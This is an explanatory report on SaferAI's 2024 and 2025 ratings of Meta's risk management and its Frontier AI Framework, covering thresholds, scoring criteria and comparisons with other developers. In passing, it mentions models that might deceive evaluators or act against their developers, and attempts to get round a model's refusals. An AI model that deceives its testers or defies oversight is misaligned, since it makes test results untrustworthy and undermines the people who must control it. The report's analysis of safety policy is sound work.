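# SaferAI's ratings of Meta's risk management and Frontier AI Framework

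## The first rating in October 2024 and Meta's framework of February 2025

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that rates how well AI companies manage the risk of catastrophic harm from their most capable models. In its first ratings, in October 2024, it placed Meta, which develops the Llama models, among the lowest of six companies. Meta published a policy on such risks, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Meta scored 22% and ranked third of five companies. Meta replaced the policy with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in 2026.

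A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risk from its most capable models. In most of these frameworks, the company names some dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and says in advance what it will do if a model turns out to have one, such as tightening security or holding back the release. Companies began to publish these policies voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

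### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, Meta promised to publish a safety framework. It was one of sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, that agreed to voluntary commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced the agreement on 21 May, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish its framework by the next summit, due in France in early 2025.

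The companies also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. They could define a threshold by the model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had crossed it. They did not have to quantify the risk they would accept.

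The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, includes statements from many of those involved. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, welcomed the pledge to halt models that present extreme risks, but said regulation would have to accompany it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, talked about Llama 3, free safety tools for developers and the value of democratising access to AI. He did not mention thresholds or the possibility that Meta might withhold a model.

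Meta had not yet published a framework when SaferAI issued its first ratings in October 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who work at SaferAI, count twelve companies that have published one, and they have graded all twelve on 65 weighted criteria.

### The ratings of 2 October 2024

*Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported the results in TIME on the day of their release. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told Chow that the ratings would "fill a hole" while governments made no such assessments themselves. He hoped AI companies would adopt principles from nuclear power, biosafety and aviation, which manage risk in much the same way although they deal with very different objects. SaferAI designed its grading to be compatible with the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima Process. SaferAI received most of its funding from the nonprofit Founders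 Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Bengio endorsed the ratings, arguing that companies should not assess themselves.

SaferAI assessed the companies' red teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws), threat analysis and plans for reducing risk, but did not test any models itself. It considered all of a company's public documents, so a company without a safety framework could still earn points from other sources, such as a research paper that described its tests.

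SaferAI graded companies from 0, for non-existent risk management, to 5, and called anything above 4 strong. The grades covered three areas. For risk identification, SaferAI assessed whether a company had looked systematically for ways its models could cause harm, including ways nobody had yet described. For risk tolerance and analysis, it assessed how much risk the company would accept and how it would know that a model had exceeded that amount. Risk mitigation included three kinds of measures: containment measures, which protect a model's weights from theft or leaks; deployment measures, such as refusals and monitoring, which guard against misuse; and assurance processes, which are meant to show that a model is safe even if it might act against its developers' wishes. SaferAI left out risk governance, meaning who decides about risk in a company, who can challenge them and who checks. It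 considered governance important, but thought that good governance would already show up in the other grades and that a separate grade might count it twice.

SaferAI attached the most importance to risk tolerance, and the companies fell furthest short on it. Risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. SaferAI argues that every company already has one, whether or not it publishes it. Suppose two people disagree about whether certain safeguards are enough for a model that could help someone kill a million people. One puts the chance at 5%, which amounts to an expected 50,000 deaths, and finds that acceptable. The other might agree about the 5% and still object. Further testing of the model would not settle the matter, because they disagree about how much risk is tolerable. A company that publishes only a list of dangerous capabilities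 has still made a choice about how much risk to accept, but has not disclosed it.

SaferAI wanted companies to state their risk tolerance first, then use it to pair levels of capability with the safeguards that keep the risk tolerable once a model reaches them. Its later ratings use the term "key risk indicators" for measures of how dangerous a model is, such as a score on a hacking test, and "key control indicators" for measures of how well a safeguard works.

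No company came close to a strong grade. Anthropic scored highest with 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and the French company Mistral AI "very weak". Elon Musk's xAI got 0 because, Campos said, it had published almost nothing about risk management.

Chow gives Meta's label but not its score. The only clue to the score comes from Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which reports on the following year's ratings and mentions that Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in 2024. DeepMind ranked behind Anthropic, which scored 2.2, so Meta must have scored below about 1.1. Neither article gives Meta's sub-scores or SaferAI's reasons for the grade. The reasons SaferAI published in 2025 don't explain the 2024 grade, because they concern a framework that Meta had not yet released at the time.

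Other observers described Meta's risk management at the time. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, a critique of a competitor's policy that also surveys the rest of the industry, credits Meta with having started to test for dangerous capabilities with Llama 3, including chemical, biological and some cyber capabilities, but notes that Meta had made no commitments that depended on the results. In December 2024, a panel of academics and nonprofit leaders graded six companies for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* and put Meta last, with an F and a score of 0.65 out of 4.3. Meta's score was low partly because it had not published a framework. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by then, and the other three companies each got 0.35 for that part of the index. Meta earned a D+ on risk assessment. The reviewers acknowledged that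 it tested models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, but objected that it had not addressed autonomy, scheming or persuasion.

### What Meta promised in February 2025

Meta published the Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, shortly before the summit in France. The accompanying announcement, Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), opens by defending what Meta calls open source AI. The more exact term is open-weight release, which means publishing a model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta called this "not optional" and essential to American leadership in technology. Open release makes risk harder to manage under Meta's framework than under those of companies that keep their models on their own servers, because Meta cannot take back weights once people have downloaded them.

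In its framework, Meta (2025) commits to managing the risk of catastrophic outcomes from its "most advanced models". The introduction extends this to models that match or exceed the best in existence, which is also the Seoul definition, but the glossary mentions only models that exceed them. A new Llama model that only matched the best existing models would therefore be covered according to the introduction but not the glossary.

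Most safety frameworks start from capabilities. Meta starts from outcomes, on the ground that the same capability can serve good and bad ends and that the disasters worth preventing change more slowly than the technology does. An outcome belongs in the framework only if it passes all four of these tests:

- It is plausible, in the sense that Meta can trace a causal path to it and simulate at least part of that path.
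- It is catastrophic, with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects.
- It is "net new": nobody can already bring it about with existing tools at that scale, with that kind of perpetrator or at that cost.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, so that the damage is either immediate or impossible to repair.

Six outcomes passed the tests. Three concern computer security: an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network (Cyber 1), automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them (Cyber 2), and widespread economic damage from long-running scams (Cyber 3). The other three concern chemical and biological weapons. CB 1 is the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In CB 2, highly skilled people obtain high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known agents, and in CB 3 they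 develop high-impact biological weapons with new properties. The tests exclude slower harms almost by definition, because a gradual harm that society could still repair fails the last test, however large it grows.

For each catastrophic outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which are ways someone could use a model to bring about that outcome. In CB 1, for instance, a small group without much training consistently carries out complex laboratory protocols. Meta lists examples of the "enabling capabilities" that a model would need for each scenario, but withholds the detailed steps for security reasons.

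The thresholds depend on how much a model would help someone carry out a threat scenario. Such help is usually called uplift.

| Threshold | Which models it covers | Who may have access | What Meta promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Models that give no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Depends on the release plan | Release, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the release plan |
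| High | Models that give significant uplift but do not enable any threat scenario | A core research team | No release; safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Models that would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, where Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | A small number of experts | A stop to development |

Meta also promises to protect the model against hacking and theft at the high and critical thresholds. At the critical threshold, where theft would matter most, it promises this only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

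The decision process has three stages. While planning a model, Meta picks a reference class of comparable models, its own and other companies', and uses it to judge whether the new one is developing as expected. If Meta expects the model to go well beyond the current frontier, it examines in advance whether the model could bring new kinds of threat. During development, Meta tests the model, assesses the risks and adds safeguards. Finally, a leadership team reviews the remaining risk and either approves the release or asks for more safeguards or information. Below the critical threshold, the team also considers the model's benefits, which Meta admits are about as hard to quantify as the risks.

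### Cyber 1 from threat scenario to decision

In Cyber 1, for example, the outcome is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice, with up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication. In the single threat scenario, a model gets into the network by itself, moves from machine to machine, gains greater access rights, finds the sensitive data and copies it out, all without human help, to hold the company to ransom or steal its most valuable intellectual property. The operation must cost significantly less than the same service on the black market, or take only a short time.

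The enabling capability Meta names is reliably solving complex "capture the flag" challenges at a professional level. In these exercises, participants break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. Meta first tests for this on an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training. If the model falls short, Meta continues training and keeps monitoring it. Meta says current tests do not allow a fixed numerical pass mark, so a group of experts reviews the evidence and decides whether the performance is sufficient.

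If so, Meta tests whether the model could carry out the scenario itself, giving it the kind of software tools that a real attacker might add. If the model gives an attacker little extra help, it counts as moderate risk, and Meta may release it, including its weights. If it makes attackers much better at some of the key tasks but cannot complete the operation, it counts as high risk, and Meta limits access to the core research team until safeguards reduce the risk.

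If the model can do everything a threat scenario requires, and the attack would not happen without it, Meta pauses development and tries to reduce the risk to moderate. It also repeats its threat modelling to check whether any barrier remains between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds another threat scenario to the framework and reassesses the model, which can then drop from critical to high. Otherwise, development stays paused until adequate safeguards exist.

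This last step makes some sense for biological weapons, because a person who has mastered a laboratory protocol still has much to do before they have a weapon. It is odd for Cyber 1, where the threat scenario and the outcome are nearly the same event. A model that has taken over a fully patched corporate network on its own has already done what the outcome describes, and it is hard to think what further barrier Meta could find in a second round of analysis. The procedure still lets Meta redraw the scenarios after a model has met one of them.

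The words "in the planned deployment" also limit the critical threshold. A model that Meta could not make safe as an open-weight release might be safe enough behind filters on Meta's own servers. On a literal reading, the threshold would not apply to the server deployment, so Meta's promise to stop development would apply only when it has no workable plan left.

### Early reactions

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, responded the week the framework was published. It found it refreshing that Meta conceded some models may be too dangerous to release, but noted that Meta had already committed in Seoul to producing such a framework. Its main objection was that the framework covers only misuse. The Center thought it strange to ignore how the coming AI agents might lead to a catastrophe.

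That is right about the outcomes but not quite right about agents. Cyber 1 and Cyber 3 are about models that act on their own for long periods. The framework doesn't cover agents that do so against the wishes of the people in charge of them. In each threat scenario, the model serves a human attacker or fraudster, and Meta defines threat modelling as the study of how such people could use a model. Meta mentions deception by a model once, as something that might make test results unreliable.

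The Center also found the phrase "uniquely enable" unclear, asking whether a model would count if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same. Under the lenient definition in the framework's glossary, a model meets the critical threshold only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If a competitor's model would do just as well, neither meets the threshold. Meta's measure of uplift has a similar weakness, because it compares people who have the new model with a control group who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. That baseline includes Meta's own earlier releases, and each dangerous model that reaches the public raises it for the next one.

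Another complaint was that a model must show all the enabling capabilities to cross a threshold, so a model that helped with only one important step would not cross it. This is true of the critical threshold but overstated for the high threshold, where significant uplift on key tasks is enough. But under the framework, closer testing only "may include" the studies that would measure uplift, so a model with one dangerous skill could pass without anyone measuring how much that skill would help an attacker.

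Another early reader was very happy to see the framework, which went meaningfully further than he had expected of Meta, but he doubted that "high" and "critical" risk really differ. The framework describes a high-risk model as one that gives significant uplift toward a threat scenario, and a critical-risk model as one that makes the scenario possible. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. If a group would have failed at a laboratory protocol but succeeds with the model's help, the model has both given significant uplift and enabled the scenario. The choice of label matters because Meta may continue developing a high-risk model but must pause work on a critical one.

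Meta's senior managers approve the final assessment of uplift, with advice from outside experts "where appropriate". The Center for AI Policy observed that nothing in the United States required Meta to follow its framework.

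## How the 2025 ratings were made and where Meta came

After the first ratings, SaferAI replaced its three areas and 0-to-5 scale with 65 criteria, each scored from 0% to 100%, and stopped giving credit for anything outside a company's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the new method in detail.

### The 65 criteria

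The criteria come from a model of good risk management that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, published with colleagues in 2025. The model adapts established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. SaferAI calls it an aspirational benchmark and does not claim that any AI company could meet all of it today. It is meant to show how far companies are from what regulators and investors might expect of a high-risk industry. Low scores partly reflect how young the field is, since the older industries had decades to develop their methods.

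The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds the ways its models could cause harm, including ways nobody has described yet, and how it traces the steps from model to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers the company's risk tolerance and how it turns that into measurable thresholds.
- Risk treatment covers containment measures, deployment measures and assurance processes, and whether the company keeps checking that they work.
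- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits them and what the company tells outsiders.

SaferAI still wants companies to pair thresholds on key risk indicators with thresholds on key control indicators. If the safeguards fall short of the required level, the company should pause development or deployment until they reach it.

Each criterion has a checklist. For example, one criterion is that a company has defined its risk tolerance at least in words. To meet it, the framework must state the most risk the company will accept in each area, either as an amount of harm, such as economic damage for hacking or a number of deaths for biological weapons, or by describing a scenario. Other criteria require the risk tolerance to be stated in numbers.

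SaferAI scores a criterion 0% if the framework does not mention it, 10% if the framework barely acknowledges it, 25% for partial coverage with few details, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Substantial detail with only minor gaps scores 75%, comprehensive treatment 90%, and the highest possible standard 100%. The definitions of the higher scores refer to thorough or exemplary "implementation", but the raters saw only the text of the framework, so a company can score high by describing a practice well even if it does not follow it.

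A company that says it "may" do something scores lower than one that says it "will", because a framework is supposed to settle in advance what the company will do, so that employees, regulators and the public can examine it. On some criteria, a company can make up for a weaker promise by letting outside auditors check what it does.

The criteria also carry different weights. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, a sheet of SaferAI's scores from mid-2025, a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short counts for 20% of a group of criteria, that group counts for 65% of its dimension, and the dimension counts for 25% of the total. The halting policy therefore counts for just over 3% of a company's final score.

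For the twelve-company study, one SaferAI researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores to check that they were well reasoned and consistent across companies. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, SaferAI published a score, quotations, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. This makes the ratings unusually easy to check, because a reader who thinks Meta deserved a higher score for a passage can look up the passage and the reason for the score.

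### Third of five, then fourth of twelve

SaferAI released its second ratings on 17 July 2025. TIME reported scores for five companies: 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. Meta ranked third among these five. No company was rated better than "weak". The Future of Life Institute's end-of-July newsletter, *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* (2025), describes the ratings as covering twelve companies, all with "weak to very weak" practices.

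Stelling and colleagues published scores for all twelve companies in December 2025 and revised their study in March 2026. Meta came fourth with 21%.

| Company | July 2025, as reported by TIME | Twelve-company study |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | – | 24% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |
| Microsoft | – | 18% |
| Amazon | – | 18% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |
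| NVIDIA | – | 16% |
| Magic | – | 11% |
| Naver | – | 10% |
| Cohere | – | 8% |

The median was 18%, so Meta was slightly above the middle of a low-scoring group. Anthropic and OpenAI were far ahead of the rest, and only eight percentage points separated G42 in third place from xAI in eighth. The group leaves out the companies that would have done worst, the six that SaferAI counted as having promised a framework in Seoul and not published one. One of them was Mistral AI, which had shared Meta's "very weak" label in 2024. If SaferAI had given these companies zeros, the median would have been lower and Meta would have looked better by comparison.

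Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Their summary gives 54%, while their detailed results give 51%. With either figure, Meta could more than double its 21% score by making only promises that other companies have already made, so the novelty of the field does not fully excuse its score.

G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, ranks just above Meta. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which it discloses in the study. This connection matters even if the scores are unbiased, because a company advised by the organisation that set the criteria has a good chance of covering them. Without G42, Meta would be third of eleven, still twelve points behind OpenAI.

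### Whether Meta improved

Meta's score was 14% in October 2024, according to TIME, and rose eight points to 22% over the next nine months. Only xAI gained more. On the old scale, 14% is 0.7 out of 5, which fits the "very weak" label. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gives the same two scores for Meta and reports that developers were generally improving their practices.

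The scores cannot support that conclusion for Meta, because its 14% in 2024 and its 22% in 2025 are based on entirely different documents. In 2024, SaferAI considered everything a company had published, and Meta had no safety framework. In 2025, SaferAI considered only the framework. Meta's score could therefore have changed even if it had kept testing and releasing models exactly as before.

SaferAI had three reasons for changing to grading frameworks alone. First, a framework commits a company to continuing to manage risk, while a research paper or a model card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) may describe something the company did only once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but SaferAI could not tell whether the company still did this. Second, large companies publish more than small ones, which could give them an advantage. Third, model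 cards vary so much in detail, even within one company, that they are hard to grade consistently. These are good reasons, but they also mean that the 2024 scores are a poor baseline.

SaferAI also changed its criteria, and told TIME that its more detailed method accounted for some of the differences between the two rounds. Anthropic's score fell partly because it dropped commitments on insider threats from its policy days before releasing its Claude 4 models. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much of any company's change in score came from the new method rather than from changes at the company.

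Ranks are somewhat easier to compare, because a stricter or looser scale affects every company. Among the five companies in both rounds, Meta moved from fourth to third by overtaking Google DeepMind. But the narrower scope affected the two companies differently. Campos told TIME that Google scored comparatively low despite some good safety research, because its policies contain few solid commitments. In 2024, research could still earn points. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's score that year was twice Meta's, or about 28%. If Google DeepMind had kept that score, Meta would have stayed fourth with its 22%.

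The separate governance dimension, which SaferAI had left out in 2024, also affects the order. In the twelve-company study, Meta and Google DeepMind both average 23% over the other three dimensions. Meta ranks above Google DeepMind only because it scores slightly higher on governance, the weakest dimension for both. Governance lowers Meta's average, so adding it cannot explain Meta's higher score.

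Meta's stated commitments improved between the two rounds of ratings. In October 2024 it had no published policy on catastrophic risk, and by the following summer it had one that SaferAI considered about as good as Google DeepMind's. The ratings give no evidence either way about whether Meta had become better at managing risk.

### Why other raters put Google DeepMind ahead

Meta also scored well below Google DeepMind on two other scorecards from the same month. In one of them, AI Lab Watch (2025), the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 21% in mid-July. (SaferAI cites a version with 20% for Google DeepMind.) Stein-Perlman scores what companies do about extreme risks in seven categories, none of which is the quality of a written framework. Risk assessment, which covers tests and experiments that show whether a model has dangerous capabilities, carries the most weight.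 Google DeepMind got 29% in that category and Meta got 1%.

Meta scored zero in four of the other categories: preventing misuse, preparing for extreme security, sharing information about risks, and planning. Almost four of its five points came from research that helps other people work on safety. Stein-Perlman calls his scores and weights "largely judgment calls", and in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* he wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers but thought them much better than nothing. A difference of a few points on his scorecard would mean little, but a 16-point gap, with Meta close to zero in six of the seven categories, is harder to attribute to his judgment.

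The other scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the summer edition of the index that placed Meta last in 2024. Six experts graded seven companies in six domains. Meta received a D and Google DeepMind a C-. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and the overall score is the average of the six domains.

| Domain | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.0 | 1.8 |
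| Current harms | 1.65 | 2.5 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Existential safety | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Governance and accountability | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Information sharing | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Overall | 1.06 | 1.76 |

For the safety frameworks domain, the panel worked from SaferAI's analysis and gave the two companies the same grade. Panel members could weight SaferAI's criteria as they saw fit, and one said they had put more emphasis on risk treatment and governance. The two sets of raters therefore nearly agree about Meta when they look at the same documents, and their disagreement comes from the rest of the index.

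Nearly half of the gap comes from information sharing. Meta lost points there because its leaders publicly play down extreme risks, and because it was one of only two companies from G7 countries that had not reported on its risk management under the G7's Hiroshima Process. In the domain on current harms, the panel criticised Meta's open-weight releases because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards with further training. On risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute compared what the companies had published about their latest models. Meta reported that it had tested whether Llama 4 Maverick helps with weapons and cyberattacks, but gave almost no details and no numerical results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind named its tests and published results that readers could compare with those of other models.

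SaferAI says the assessments measure different things and complement each other. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and more detailed ones on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the reports did not take all of the company's safety work into account. SaferAI's rating deliberately does not cover all of that work.

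This answer explains the disagreement well, but it also limits what Meta's score can mean. The ratings show only that Meta's written promises were slightly firmer and more detailed than Google DeepMind's. Readers could easily take Meta's higher score to mean that it is the safer developer, because SaferAI presents its results as ratings of risk management. The other two raters looked at what the companies had done on testing, and both put Google DeepMind well ahead.

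### The limits SaferAI acknowledges

Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may do more than it publishes, in which case its score is too low. SaferAI thinks this is partly the company's own fault, since the criteria cover things it ought to make public. A company may also break its promises. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework said it would share test results. Meta's framework describes a careful progression from threat scenarios to tests to a decision, but Meta published so little about its tests on Llama 4 that outsiders could not tell whether it had followed this process.

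SaferAI also scores whether a company has made a commitment, regardless of the commitment's quality. A company can earn a high mark for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Meta's firm promise to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold scores well, even though few models might ever meet the framework's narrow definition of that threshold.

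Finally, scoring takes judgment. SaferAI concedes that the line between 25% and 50% is not always sharp and that reasonable people could read the same passage differently. Its researchers discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, but outsiders might still score differently. When companies are this close together, small differences in interpretation can change their order. On the mid-2025 score sheet, Meta got 90% for its policy of halting development and Google DeepMind got 10%. That difference is worth 2.6 points of the final score, and Meta led Google DeepMind by two points in July 2025.

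## The criteria that raised and lowered Meta's score

Meta earned its highest marks for describing how a catastrophe could happen and its lowest for governance. In the March 2026 revision of their twelve-company study, Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's Frontier AI Framework these scores:

| Dimension | Meta | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
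| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |

The four dimensions are weighted equally, so Meta's overall score is their average, 21.25%, which rounds to 21%. Meta finished behind third-place G42 because of its lower governance score. Across the other three dimensions, Meta averages 23% and G42 averages 20%.

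### Threat scenarios and missing risks

Meta scored 41% for risk modelling (tracing the steps from a model to a harm), the highest of the twelve companies and ahead of xAI's 31%. Meta published at least one threat scenario for each of its six catastrophic outcomes. SaferAI gave it 50% for these scenarios and 50% for explaining its method. For a higher mark, SaferAI wanted Meta to set out the individual steps more precisely, using tools such as fault trees (diagrams of the combinations of events that lead to a failure). xAI gives more of this detail, breaking the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five concrete steps, which SaferAI considers the best published example.

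Meta did much worse on its choice of risks, scoring 18%. Its framework covers computer security and chemical and biological weapons, but leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion, the automation of AI research and loss of control over AI systems. Meta got only 10% for explaining these gaps. The framework includes only outcomes that pass four tests, which could in principle explain the gaps, but Meta never says which test each missing risk fails. SaferAI points out that OpenAI uses very similar tests and still tracks the automation of AI research.

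Meta scored 0% on searching for risks that nobody has described yet. SaferAI wanted a commitment to open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model without a list of known dangers. The 0% lowers Meta's score but hardly affects its rank, since eight of the twelve companies got 0% and none got more than 10%.

The 0% seems too harsh. SaferAI writes that Meta mentions no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before deployment. But if Meta expects a model to go significantly beyond the current frontier, it promises to hold a threat modelling exercise in advance to help determine whether the model "may pose novel risks". SaferAI quotes this passage in its comments on risk modelling. A planning exercise is no substitute for testing the model, so a low mark is fair, but 25% for Meta's internal efforts would be defensible. That would add just under one point to Meta's total.

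SaferAI does give Meta credit for similar exercises under risk treatment, where it assesses how companies watch for new risks after release. Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes or threat scenarios, then designs tests for any they find. It scored 63% for this, the highest of the twelve. SaferAI's main reservations are that Meta does not say how often it holds these exercises, and that a model must be able to carry out an entire threat scenario before its test results trigger an exercise.

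### Risk tolerance and thresholds

Meta scored 75% for stating its risk tolerance in words, the highest score of any company. SaferAI treats the six catastrophic outcomes as an implicit statement of what Meta will not accept. These outcomes are much more specific than Google DeepMind's "heightened risk of severe harm", which earned 10%. But Meta does not say how much money counts as "widespread economic damage", whereas OpenAI quantifies severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

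A risk tolerance also needs a probability. Meta says which disasters it wants to prevent, but not how likely one would have to be before it held back a model. It scored 10% for combining scenarios with probabilities, and only because it said it hoped to encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. None of the twelve companies stated its tolerance as a severity and a probability. Meta also did not describe consulting regulators or the public about how much risk to accept. It therefore scored only 22% for setting a risk tolerance, though this was the highest score of the twelve.

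Meta's key risk indicators describe dangerous levels of skill in words, such as solving complex hacking challenges like a professional. SaferAI gave this 50%, which tied Meta with Anthropic and OpenAI for the highest score. Meta got 0% for numerical thresholds, which it says current tests do not allow. SaferAI replies that Meta could publish its current tests and thresholds, and set the thresholds cautiously until better ones exist. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell from a test result whether the model has crossed a threshold.

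Meta is even vaguer about its safeguards, and never says how effective they must be. It scored 75% for specifying who may have access to a model at the high and critical thresholds, but only 10% for its targets for safeguards against misuse. For a high-risk model, it promises safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate levels". For a moderate-risk model, the safeguards "will depend on the result of evaluations and the release strategy".

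Meta's promise to stop development scored 50%, the same as the promises of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. SaferAI praised Meta's clear process for a model that reaches the critical threshold, but marked Meta down for not explaining how it would secure the model during the pause or when it would withdraw a model already in use.

### The dispute over "uniquely enable"

SaferAI also objects to the promise to stop because the words "uniquely enable" make the critical threshold depend on what others already offer. It would prefer a threshold based on the harm itself. If every company compares itself with the others, one company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for all of them.

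The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, made the opposing case in 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, it argued that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The argument has some merit. If a competitor already offers a model that can take over a corporate network, Meta may prevent few attacks by withholding its own, and it loses business.

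However, the Forum's argument is about fairness between competitors, while SaferAI's is about total risk, so both can be right. If each company adds only a little risk, the total could become intolerable without any company crossing its own threshold. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may need some way to coordinate, which would also address the Forum's concern.

The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI graded also included a relative standard. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed a dangerous model without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make a case to the US government for regulation. Meta's comparison is part of the definition of its threshold, so Meta does not have to announce an exception or explain itself to anyone, which makes its use of a relative standard harder for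 outsiders to notice.

SaferAI has scored relative standards inconsistently. In 2025, Google DeepMind added a clause that lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues list this among the changes that lowered the company's score for risk tolerance. Meta's thresholds have relied on a similar comparison from the start, but Meta got the highest score on that criterion, and SaferAI does not mention "uniquely enable" when explaining that score.

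### Safeguards and testing

Meta got 10% for its containment measures, the security that protects a model's weights, and 75% on a separate criterion for specifying who may have access. Meta says that only a small group may use a dangerous model and that it will protect the model against theft, but it doesn't say what this protection consists of. Amazon, which scored highest on containment measures with 74%, spends nearly three pages on its security and names the encryption standards it uses.

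Meta scored 25% for its deployment measures. It lists several, including further training, misuse filters, blocking users in certain places and releasing a model in stages, but does not say which it would use at which threshold. It promises to test its safeguards against attacks, such as attempts to get round a model's refusals, but only for models that it is not considering for external release, and these are the models that the fewest people can attack.

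Meta scored 8% for assurance processes, which deal with models that might defy their developers. It has no plan to develop such processes, and it earned most of its points by acknowledging that deception by a model could make test results unreliable. The whole industry is weak in this area, as the median score was 6% and the highest was OpenAI's 30%.

Most companies also lack a firm testing schedule, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on this criterion. Meta says it typically repeats its tests as a model nears the end of training, but it got 0% because it doesn't commit to a fixed interval. Anthropic got 100% for promising new tests both after a set time and after a set increase in the computing power used for training. Naver, a South Korean company with a total score of 10%, got 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. A schedule matters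 because users can make a model more capable after its release, for instance by connecting it to new tools. Meta says it takes such tools into account when it tests a model, but it doesn't say when it would test the model again.

Meta also provides for very few outside checks. It often mentions external experts, but usually with a qualification such as "where appropriate". They mainly help it think of threats or try to break its models, which SaferAI counts as advice. Meta got 0% on the criteria for having third parties confirm that its security is adequate, confirm that its safeguards against misuse are adequate, and review its test methods. It also got 0% on the criterion for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, but so did every other company.

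### Governance

Risk governance has six parts with different weights:

| Part | Weight | Meta's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 30% | 7.5 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 21% | 4.2 |
| Audit | 20% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Oversight | 20% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 3% | 0.3 |
| Transparency | 5% | 33% | 1.7 |
| Total | 100% | | 14.7 |

About half of the points come from decision-making. Meta got 75% for describing how it decides whether to develop and release a model, one of the highest marks on that criterion. But it describes the people who decide only as "a leadership team" and "senior decision-makers", and assigns no executive to any particular risk.

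Meta scores lowest on whether anyone can check or overrule its decisions about AI risk. It mentions no executive in charge of risk, no internal audit and no board committee that oversees these decisions. OpenAI's board has a safety committee and can reverse management's decisions. Anthropic has an executive responsible for carrying out its policy, a trust outside the board that receives its safety reports, and a process for employees to report violations anonymously.

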